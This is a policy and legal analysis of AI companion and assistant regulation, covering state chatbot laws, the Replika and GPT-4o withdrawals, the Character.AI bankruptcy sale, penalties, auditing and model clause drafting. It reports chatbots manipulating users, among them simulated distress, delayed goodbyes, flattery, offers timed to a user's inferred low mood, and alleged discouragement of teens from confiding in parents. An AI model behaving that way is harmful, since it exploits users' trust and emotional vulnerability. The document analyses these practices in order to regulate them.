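SB 1119 lets operators either determine each user's age or give everyone the main protections for children. Under the second option, nobody can change the default settings, such as the daily time limits, unless the operator actually knows that the user is not a child. Few operators of general assistants will want to cut off every adult in California after two hours, so most will probably check ages. A better design would apply the rules against simulated distress and delayed goodbyes to everyone without an age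 check, since those rules deprive adults of almost nothing. Only the limits that adults might reasonably want to lift, such as those on time or romantic role-play, would depend on age.

### Two vetoes

Governors Gavin Newsom of California and Katie Hobbs of Arizona have both vetoed chatbot bills. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the same day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companion chatbots for children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of listed harms. Newsom wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might lead to a total ban on minors using these products. DLA Piper points out that the bill defined companions much more narrowly than the Connecticut law that followed it, so his objection applies even more strongly to Connecticut's law. A year later, Newsom signed SB 1119, which pursues much of the same aim through reasonable measures, audits and parental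 controls. This suggests that he objected to AB 1064's method.

Supporters of the Connecticut approach can defend a total ban for children by arguing that a company that cannot keep its product from encouraging self-harm should not offer it to a 13-year-old. That argument is strong for a companion app whose purpose is intimacy, but weaker for a general assistant, which children also use to learn and which may be where a frightened child first asks for help.

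### Cognitive liberty and the adult's choice

Cognitive liberty supports both sides of the argument about adults. It is a reason to stop an operator from working around a user's judgement, as in version C. It also covers an adult's freedom to use technologies that affect their own mind, including companions, at least in the versions that Bublitz and Farahany defend. Bill Buckbee, a Connecticut legislator, said that companions can help older people "who are alone and need somebody to talk to", according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). Chatbot laws "seek to regulate loneliness", according to an IAPP column.

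The freedom extends to choosing to be persuaded. People ask to be talked into exercising or out of calling an ex-partner, and some want a companion that they know flatters them. A state that forbade this for their own good would be deciding which influences adults may choose, which is close to what cognitive liberty was meant to prevent. The evidence for such a ban is also thin. The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged in its analysis of AB 2023 that the full effects of people turning to AI in place of human connection are unknown.

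A user's choice to use a companion is a weaker defence of the product when the product changes the user. Someone who signed up for a cheerful companion did not agree to what it would become after a year of learning how to keep them talking. Dependence can also make it hard for users to leave when they want to. Both points support rules that keep the choice open, but neither justifies banning companions for adults. An adult should be able to set a time limit that the assistant cannot talk them out of, turn flattery off, and leave without an appeal to stay. An operator that wants to time offers to a user's mood could ask for that permission separately, though a legislature could fairly conclude that hardly anyone would grant it when thinking clearly and ban the practice outright. Such a ban would leave companions available and allow operators to make the same offers at other times.

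Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in 2025, and legislators elsewhere, including in New Hampshire and Ohio, have proposed others. Under Montana's act, the government may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A state rule that stopped adults from running an AI companion on their own computers would be hard to justify under that test.

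However, the right belongs to whoever uses the computers, including the operator. A company could invoke it against a rule on version C, but a user could not invoke it against the company, because it limits only government. Montana's act does recognize a compelling interest in acting against conduct that deceptively or fraudulently harms the public. That should protect a ban on secretly timed appeals, but it gives less support to a ban on appeals whose timing the operator has disclosed. A drafter in such a state should record evidence that the practice impairs people's decisions, explain why disclosure would not be enough, and limit the ban to commercial uses of the inference. Montana's act is also an ordinary statute, so the legislature can make an exception to it in any chatbot law. Cognitive liberty, by contrast, would give users a claim to have their judgement respected, and a rule that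 relies on it should name the user as the person it protects.

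## When an assistant is changed, withdrawn or sold

An adult who freely chose an assistant can still lose it. The operator in the example could replace the model, remove a feature, close the service or sell it to another company, any of which could undo part of what the user has built over eighteen months. The neuroright to psychological continuity seems to fit, but it protects the user's habitual thoughts and preferences, not the software. Someone who grieves because a companion has become less affectionate may have the same preferences and habits as the week before. A claim under this right therefore needs evidence that the loss disrupts the user's own mind, or an argument that the software is part of that mind.

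### Replika without role-play

In early 2023, many users of the companion app Replika paid for erotic role-play with their companions. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered its developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company removed the feature worldwide without warning. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject", and moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

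De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from these forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts, and posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. There was no similar shift towards negative posts in the same weeks of 2022. The researchers read 100 posts that software had labelled sad and found that 65 did express sadness and 40 blamed it on losing the companion altogether. Angry and grieving people post more than contented ones, so these figures show that the change hurt some users badly but not what share of users it hurt.

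In the same paper, researchers tested a remedy by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn, from 0 to 100. The average was 8 if nothing changed and 51 if the companion turned cold and rejected them. It was 39 if the company also let them return to the old version, which removed just over a quarter of the increase. In another experiment, users who imagined a companion that understood them better mourned slightly more than if nothing had changed (21 against 14). The average was 40 if the improved companion could also love hundreds of other people at once. A rule that requires notice only when a product gets worse would not cover such updates, since engineers would call them improvements.

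### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts made under the hashtag #Keep4o in nine days of August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Posts that complained of losing a choice were more likely than others to mention users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%). They were not clearly more likely to express grief, which suggests that users resented the way OpenAI made the change, separately from their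 grief over losing the model.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts under the hashtag, from 6,270 accounts, up to March 2026. A language model sorted them by demand. In 46% of the 27,560 posts with a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and in 42% they wanted to keep the model or get it back. About 12% asked for fairer notice or a better replacement, and only 1% for compensation. The percentages are rough because Wu has so far checked the sorting only in part, and only for users' reasons. They also cover only people who joined a protest, who averaged almost ten posts each, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of other users.

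*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the best source of evidence across many products. It covers 30 changes and shutdowns on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 20 cases the operator gave no adequate warning, and in 22 it gave no practical help, such as an export tool, a refund or temporary access to the old version. For 19 of the events, the study used software to scan about seven million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after, with three unaffected forums as a comparison. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the events. On several measures, the reaction was worse where the change cut off a way of relating to the companion, and where the operator offered no practical help.

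Do and colleagues included shutdowns and other complete losses of access, but otherwise only events that had already drawn complaints, so their results are weak evidence about routine updates. They also measured forums, where new people may arrive to post about a crisis. The distress looks real, but none of these studies followed individuals long enough to show whether their personality or habits changed. On present evidence, a user could show harm more easily than a breach of psychological continuity.

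### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) said that it was seeking to sell or license all or substantially all of its assets, which included users' accounts and chats. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that state attorneys general put the number of accounts at more than 21 million, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Harrison Dupré reported in December that the data also included locations and "risk scores". A risk score is presumably the company's own conclusion about a user, so a rule that protected only chats would not cover it.

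*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise on which data the company could sell and on what terms. So did 39 states and Washington, D.C. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

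In November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. It tried to keep the backer secret, but the judge made it name Octave Advisors, an investment firm. By then 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale. Phil Weiser of Colorado said that families "never imagined those conversations could be auctioned off to the highest bidder".

Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.ai's app and ongoing business. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company valued the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and said Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of its intellectual property and for certain legal claims. It said the service would keep running and users' data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.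 The court still had to approve the sale in early December. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the deal at $24.7 million, or about $1.18 per account, though that sum also covers the brand, the apps and the models.

The exception for minors depends on the company knowing which users are minors. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 would have their chats transferred with the adults'. A drafter should also cover what adult users wrote as children.

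American law protects personal data less in a bankruptcy sale than its privacy acts might lead users to expect. The federal Bankruptcy Code restricts the sale of personal information if the company's privacy policy promised not to transfer it to outsiders. A company can avoid that restriction if its policy allows transfers in a bankruptcy, which is why Character Technologies relied on its policy. State law often has a similar gap. Under California's privacy act and Washington's health data act, a buyer's takeover of a bankrupt business and its data is not normally a "sale", provided the buyer follows the act. Washington's requirement of a signed authorisation would therefore not stop such a transfer.

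### If the assistant does the work of memory

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers offered an argument that would bring some software within a right over the mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. The argument runs as follows:

1. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there.
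2. Otto wants to visit it too, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there.
3. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga.
4. If a thing belongs to a mind because of the work it does, the notebook is part of Otto's mind.
5. Someone who destroys the notebook therefore damages Otto's mind, and not only his property.

Cassinadri applies this to the case of Rita Leggett, who had epilepsy and a brain implant that warned her of coming seizures in time to take medication. She came to regard the implant as part of herself. After doctors removed it against her wishes, the seizures returned and she lost the sense of who she had become. Another patient with the same kind of implant felt sick all the time and no longer in control. Cassinadri concludes that a device is part of the self only if the person depends on it, experiences it as their own and can judge whether it serves their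 aims.

If a device passes that test, Cassinadri proposes two layers of protection. The first protects the biological person from harmful influences that bypass their reasoning, including influences from the device itself. The second protects the device from interference that alters how it works. The first layer takes priority because a device matters morally only because of the person who relies on it. Cassinadri's example closest to an AI assistant is a life-logging tool that helps someone with Alzheimer's remember their own past. Erasing the records that support the person's sense of self would breach their cognitive liberty, mental integrity and psychological continuity.

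The theory separates records that the operator of the assistant in the example would normally keep in one file. The appointments, plans and reflections that the user asked the assistant to keep could count as part of the user's memory. The depression note could not, because the user has never seen it and cannot judge it. Deleting the records the user asked for could therefore harm the user in a way that deleting the note would not. In version C, the first layer would justify changing the assistant to stop the timed sales appeals, even if the user depended on the assistant and objected.

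The theory fits companions less well. Otto uses his notebook as his memory, but a companion mostly keeps its user company, and a friend is not part of someone's mind, however much they would miss the friend. The people who grieved over Replika mostly described losing someone else rather than part of themselves. Philosophers also disagree about whether a tool can be part of a mind or only support it, and about how close the connection must be. A judge could hardly settle this for each user, but a legislature does not have to, because wiping someone's only diary without warning is a serious harm whether or not the diary is part of their mind.

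### Why an operator may need to change the product

A strong right to continuity would protect bad products as well as good ones. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. Users who had come to like it could have complained of a broken bond. Of the 30 events that Do and colleagues compiled, 15 happened for safety, legal or similar reasons, so a general ban on disruptive changes would often have blocked a repair. Old models also take computing power and staff that the operator could use elsewhere, and a company that had to support every version forever would release fewer or charge more.

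A rule that preserves the bond may also prolong a dependence that harms the user. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers the attachment itself a safety concern when it leads users to fight a model's retirement. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that companions, unlike people, can persist indefinitely, and that relationships with them have no natural end. It mentions Tamagotchi virtual pets as a precedent for a gentler ending, since some grew up, found a partner and left without dying. If the law protected the most dependent users most, operators that encouraged dependence would also have an excuse to keep the product unchanged.

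Both objections are strong against a right to keep a particular companion but much weaker against duties to warn people and return their records, since those duties still let the operator make the change and the user move on.

### Five possible rules

| Rule | What the user gains | Main weakness | What existing law supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time to object, save records or say goodbye | Does not prevent the loss | A duty in EU consumer law |
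| Transition period | The old version until a fixed date | Costly, and may keep a faulty model running | A right to cancel in the EU, but no right to the old version |
| Export | The records survive | The companion's manner does not | Portability in the EU and California |
| Bar on transfer in a sale | No stranger receives the chats | Users who want to stay may lose their history | Little in the United States |
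| Duty to keep the service running | The assistant itself | Nobody can perform it after a bankruptcy | No general duty |

**Notice.** Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning before the end of an immersive AI interaction reduced feelings of loss, especially among strongly attached users. The companion app Soulmate announced its closure about a week ahead, but many users still described the end as a death. A useful rule would require perhaps 30 days' notice of any change to the model, the persona, the memory or the kinds of conversation allowed, with a narrow exception for urgent safety changes. The Italian order to Replika covered only people in Italy, and the company could have restricted accounts that might belong to minors while it warned adults elsewhere.

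The EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive already covers changes beyond those needed to keep a service in line with its contract. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the operator must tell consumers reasonably in advance, and they may cancel free of charge within 30 days. This right does not apply if the operator lets them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost. Cancellation is a fair remedy for a subscriber who has lost a feature, but someone who has lost a companion gets a refund without getting the companion back.

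**Transition.** The experiment on returning to an old version favours a transition period, but *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study of posts from five Reddit communities, found that people who thought a change was reversible became trapped in attempts to fix their companion. Those who ended the relationship themselves showed more signs of closure. A transition period with a fixed end date would suit both findings. The operator would keep the old version available until then, say plainly that it will not return, and let users finish in their own time. Safety changes can sometimes follow a timetable too. When Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in 2025, it announced the ban about a month ahead and first cut their time to two hours a day.

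**Export.** The GDPR lets people obtain a machine-readable copy of the data they provided and move it to another service, if the operator processes that data by consent or under a contract. European regulators read "provided" to include records of a person's activity but not conclusions drawn from it. The right therefore covers the chats but not the depression note, although the user can still demand a copy of the note. California also requires businesses to deliver personal information in a portable form on request. A drafter could extend portability to the notes and summaries the assistant uses, since a new assistant would need them, and let users remove items first, because they might otherwise pass a wrong guess about their health to a second company.

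An export file does not include the model. One user in Lai's study wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Users can therefore switch with little loss if they use an assistant as a notebook, but not if they love its particular way of talking.

**Transfer in a sale.** Asking each user is better than banning the transfer of user data outright. A ban would protect privacy, but a companion that moved to a new owner without its chats would have no record of its user. The old operator would move an account only if the user agreed, offer everyone else an export, and delete their data after a set period. The rule should cover inferences and risk scores as well as chats, and bind the buyer to the seller's promises. Many users will never answer, so buyers will pay less and creditors will recover less. That loss is acceptable for the kind of confidences people typed into Character.AI,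 and a legislature can reduce it by allowing the brand, software and models to be sold freely.

**Keeping the service running.** Embodied, which made a companion robot called Moxie for children aged five to ten, closed when a funding round collapsed, and no law could have kept it open. It helped release OpenMoxie, which preserves the robot's basic functions without the company's servers. A law could require operators to plan for something similar, for instance by leaving the necessary software with a third party. This is riskier for a large general model, because nobody could later withdraw a version that flattered people or fed their delusions. A narrower duty makes sense for chatbots that people use as therapy. Their operators could have a duty to warn users before closing and help them find other care, as doctors are expected to do when they close a practice.

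## Enforcing the rule and checking a draft

In version C of the example, the user sees an ordinary subscription offer, and only the operator's records show why it arrived at one in the morning. The employee in version B knows about the depression note but not how much it counted. A drafter therefore has to decide who will look for breaches that victims cannot see, what these investigators may inspect, and what an operator pays when they find a breach.

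### Who can enforce

A state attorney general can demand documents before suing, so an investigator can ask for the code that schedules sales offers even if no user has complained. One suit can cover every user in the state. Operators' terms often send disputes to private arbitration, but they do not bind an attorney general. However, the office has limited capacity and also pursues scams, landlords and drug companies, so it may never contact a companion app with 4,000 users.

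A data protection authority has specialist staff. In the EU it can open an inquiry on its own initiative, order an operator to stop processing data, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Users can complain for free, and non-profits can complain on their behalf. But the authority's powers concern personal data, so it is better placed to deal with a secret profile of a user than with an AI companion that flatters people. Most US states have no such authority, though California has a privacy agency.

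Injured users have the strongest motive to sue and do not depend on a government budget. But to win, they have to learn of the breach, prove that it hurt them, and probably give the operator's lawyers their most private chats. A fixed minimum award makes harm easier to prove, because nobody has to decide how much compensation an evening of manipulation deserves. Critics expect lawyers to sue over trivial slips, such as a notice that appeared ten minutes late.

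Public prosecutors can enforce all of California's SB 1119, but a harmed child can sue only over certain duties, such as crisis response and the limits on what a chatbot may say. Under the act, a child cannot sue an operator for selling their chats, the breach a privacy drafter would worry about most. For adults, the best approach is probably to give an attorney general the power to inspect and users the right to sue over a few clearly defined acts.

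### What each penalty clause costs

The penalty clauses differ in who collects and in what they count.

- California's SB 243 gives an injured person their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* also describes the sum as "up to $1,000", but the code, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection restates it, makes $1,000 the minimum.
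- New York's 2025 law lets only the attorney general sue, for up to $15,000 "per day for a violation". The money goes to a suicide prevention fund, according to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025).
- Washington's act sets no sum. The Washington State Legislature made a breach a violation of the state's consumer protection act, under which injured people can recover actual damages. A court may increase these up to threefold, with a cap of $25,000, according to BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026).
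- SB 1119 lets prosecutors seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, in the chaptered text that CalMatters reproduces.

Suppose a faulty update to a companion app removes the notice that users are talking to an AI. The characters have human names and photographs, so users could mistake them for people. For 90 days, 200 children use the app daily, and the operator knows their ages. Each family pays $20 a month, or $60 over the period. The table applies each state's clause as if all 200 children lived there and the clause were in force.

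| Clause | Narrow count | Every child counts again every day |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | 200 × $1,000 = at least $200,000 | At least $18 million |
| New York 2025 | 90 × $15,000 = up to $1.35 million | Up to $270 million |
| Washington HB 2225 | 200 × $60 × 3 = up to $36,000 | The same |
| California SB 1119, negligent | 200 × $5,000 = up to $1 million | Up to $90 million |
| California SB 1119, intentional | 200 × $15,000 = up to $3 million | Up to $270 million |

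A judge is unlikely to award $270 million for a missing notice, but the range leaves the amount open to dispute. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out the same problem in Oregon's law, which also has a $1,000 minimum and does not define a "violation".

On the narrow counts, New York's figure grows with time but not with the number of children affected, which gives an operator a reason to fix a fault quickly. SB 1119's figure grows with the number of children but not with time. SB 243's total assumes that all 200 children can show an injury and sue. If only five do, the operator pays $5,000.

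Washington's clause is the weakest here, and weaker than the table suggests. The state's consumer protection act compensates injury to "business or property", and the state Supreme Court has held that this excludes personal injury and emotional distress. If the app were free, the families would probably recover nothing. Families who paid would have to show that the missing notice cost them the $60. The attorney general can still seek penalties under the same act.

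A rough test of whether a penalty deters is:

penalty needed = operator's gain ÷ chance of getting caught

The operator took $12,000 from these families. If it expects investigators to catch one such breach in twenty, the penalty has to exceed $240,000 to make breaking the rule unprofitable. Washington's $36,000 is far below that, and SB 1119's $1 million is above it. The $240,000 is a minimum, since the harm to a child can be far greater than what the operator earned.

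The New York State Senate's text of the state's 2026 act allows fines of up to $25,000 per violation and voids any contract term that waives liability. It also lets a court order the operator to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. For a large operator, losing a model could cost far more than any sum in the table.

### How anyone finds out

SB 1119 has the fullest set of checks, though only for children. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children and document what it did about them. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must explain why. Independent audits start by 1 January 2029 and recur every two years. The operator must also get an audit before making a major change that its own assessment rates as riskier. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause, while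 the public gets a high-level summary.

The act also has two versions of its audit section. One bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the operator and requires the lead auditor to sign under penalty of perjury. The other applies if AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, becomes law in time. It omits these rules, presumably because AB 1405 has its own.

The audits have two larger weaknesses. They check whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them, so an operator could pass even if its chatbot behaves badly. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are also exempt until 2032. That very probably includes Character.AI, judging by its sale price, and most other companion apps.

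Outsiders can check behaviour directly by holding test conversations, as De Freitas and colleagues did when they said goodbye to companion apps 200 times each. How many conversations a tester needs depends on how often the chatbot fails. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the number is roughly:

tests needed ≈ 3 ÷ failure rate

PolyBuzz tried to delay 59% of goodbyes, so four tests would be enough to catch it doing so (the formula is only accurate for rarer failures). A fault that appears in one reply out of 100 takes about 300 tests to catch, and one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Test conversations are therefore much better at catching frequent faults than rare, serious ones.

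They can even detect version C. A tester could open 200 accounts, send gloomy messages from half and cheerful messages from the other half at the same hours, and count the offers each group receives. If 30 gloomy accounts and 10 cheerful ones received an offer within an hour of a message, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The test would take weeks if the software relied on persistent memory, and an operator that recognised the accounts could follow the rule for those accounts alone. A rule should forbid operators from treating test accounts differently and protect testers from claims that they broke the terms of service.

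Incident reports can reveal the rare cases. SB 1119 requires operators to accept reports from third parties, and the attorney general must open a public complaints channel by 2028. But people can only report what they notice, so transcripts about self-harm will be submitted much more often than complaints about secretly timed offers. The June version of the bill also required the attorney general to give qualified researchers anonymised audit data, but the legislature dropped this requirement. The EU's Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers access to data from the largest online platforms, is a better model.

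The easiest way to settle version C would be a log of each time software reads a conclusion about a user's mind, which program read it, and why. No current chatbot law requires one. Without reading any chats, an auditor could use the log to see whether the sales software had ever opened the depression note.

### Colorado's proposed rules on reasonable measures

Many chatbot laws require operators to take "reasonable measures" and leave courts to interpret the phrase. Colorado's attorney general has tried to explain it in advance through draft rules. The August 2026 draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would take effect on 1 January 2027. The department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October.

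In judging measures against emotional dependence, the department would consider whether the operator:

- tested its safeguards periodically, in realistic scenarios involving minors
- checked that they still worked after updates to the model or the product
- monitored the service and acted on users' reports
- promptly fixed the weaknesses it found

The tests would look for specific behaviour, such as a chatbot claiming to be human, asking a child to keep conversations secret, or using loneliness or guilt to keep a chat going. The list omits curiosity, which worked better than guilt in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. The standard for sexual content is stricter. Operators must take "technically feasible" measures, and the department may ask whether they could have substantially altered the service or not released it.

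These factors make a vague duty much easier to check, because an operator either has test records or does not. But they set no pass mark, so an operator whose chatbot fails 2% of the tests cannot tell whether that is reasonable. NetChoice (2026), a trade group for internet companies, had asked for objective safety criteria before the draft appeared, and it was right on this point. A regulator could solve this problem by setting a maximum failure rate.

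The draft requires operators to report each year how many users they referred to crisis services, out of how many conversations, and what share of the referrals concerned a real risk. An operator can do well on that last figure while missing most real cases. If 1,000 conversations involve a real risk and the operator refers only the 100 plainest, 98 of them correctly, it reports 98% accuracy but misses 902 people. Operators must also describe how they measure missed cases, but they choose the metric. The draft should require them to report the share of real cases that the software caught.

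The reporting date also needs correcting, because the first report is due by 1 July 2027 but covers calendar year 2027, half of which will not yet have happened.

### Enforcement so far

Italy's data protection authority issued an order against Luka, the developer of the companion app Replika, in February 2023 and fined it €5 million in April 2025. The authority found that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data, given them an inadequate privacy notice, and not checked their ages. It also opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model. The case shows that an authority can order a company to stop something within days but may need two years to prove a breach. The violations were ordinary data protection ones, so the decision offers little guidance on dependence or manipulation.

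American enforcement has come mostly from attorneys general. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) calls the case the first such suit by a state. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). EPIC reports that the state also asked the court to bar OpenAI from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent.

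On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states want court orders changing the product, civil penalties and damages. Arizona's complaint comes closest to mental privacy. It alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents or friends, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has safeguards for teenagers, who spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average.

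All eight suits rely on general consumer protection law. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have passed companion chatbot laws, but Tobey and colleagues list them as taking effect in 2027. General law covers assistants as well as companions, but it works best where the operator said something false, and the operator in version C may never have done so. Such suits can still change products. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger protections for children as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

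### A checklist for a draft

Most of the failures below come from laws that are already in force or soon will be. A law's trigger can be too wide as well as too narrow. The IAPP column on chatbot laws warns that a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty may fall under rules written for companion chatbots.

| Failure | Sign in the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming avoids the trigger | Coverage depends on a sensor, a marketing label or a list of health terms | "Buys more after 11 p.m." replaces "probably depressed" |
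| The trigger covers too much | The definition depends on what a system is "capable of" | A shop's friendly chatbot becomes a companion |
| Nobody can refuse consent | Consent is required, but people who say no get no equal alternative | The promotion process in version B |
| Inferences escape | Duties cover data "collected from" or "acquired from" the user | California's right to deletion |
| A ban blocks useful recall | A limit on remembering health facts has no exception for danger | The peanut allergy in New York |
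| An exception undoes the rule | "Safety" appears without a definition | California's exception for children's memory |
| Nobody can test the duty | An adjective such as "excessive" comes with no test, record or right to inspect | Most bans on flattery |
| The victim has to discover a secret | Only injured users can sue, and only for proven losses | The $20 subscription in version C |
| Nobody can count the violations | "Per violation" has no unit | SB 243 and Oregon's law |
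| Adults get only a notice | Each rule on influence starts with "if the user is a minor" | Most of the American companion laws |
| Protection ends when the company does | "Sale" leaves out mergers and bankruptcies | Character.AI's users |

### One clause, before and after

Here is a clause of the kind that often appears in early drafts:

> An operator of an AI companion shall not use a user's health data to manipulate the user without the user's consent. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

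The clause sounds strict, but it would not stop version C. The example's assistant handles mail, so its operator will deny that it is a companion. The operator could also rename the note to avoid the term "health data." The clause has no test for "manipulate," and the operator could put consent to manipulation in the terms of service. No specific body is responsible for enforcement. For 200 users over 90 days, the penalty could be $10,000 or $180 million, depending on how violations are counted. The clause does pass two items on the list, since it protects adults and leaves useful recall alone.

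A rewritten version is longer, mainly because it has to say who checks and what they count:

> 1. An operator of a conversational AI system may use an inference about a user's emotional or mental state only to help with what the user has asked for, or to protect someone from physical danger. This applies whether or not the inference is correct, and whatever data it came from.
> 2. The operator may not use such an inference to choose the timing, wording or price of a commercial offer, or give it to the user's employer. Consent does not lift this ban.
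> 3. Paragraph 2 also covers software that learns to time offers to users' low moods without recording them, if the operator knows or should know that the software does this.
> 4. When software uses an inference outside the conversation in which it arose, the operator must log the use and its purpose, and keep the log for two years.
> 5. The attorney general may inspect the log, test the system with its own accounts, and seek up to $5,000 per violation. An affected user may recover $500 per violation without proving a loss.
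> 6. Each affected user counts as one violation for every 30 days or part of 30 days.

The same 200 users and 90 days now produce 600 violations, so the operator faces up to $3 million from the attorney general and $300,000 from users. Version A stays lawful if the gentler tone serves the user's purpose. The peanut warning is also lawful, because it relies on an allergy rather than an inference about a mental state, and the clause does not restrict ordinary memory. Paragraph 4 exempts replies within a single conversation, because logging every tactful sentence would make the important entries hard to find.

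The weakest remaining words are "what the user has asked for". An operator could argue that someone who asked for a helpful assistant also asked to hear about the paid plan. Paragraph 2 blocks that argument for sales, but not for steering users towards the operator's own news service or keeping them talking longer. A legislature could extend paragraph 2 to any use that mainly serves the operator, though that would lead to more disputes about motive. It could instead let the attorney general add named practices by regulation.
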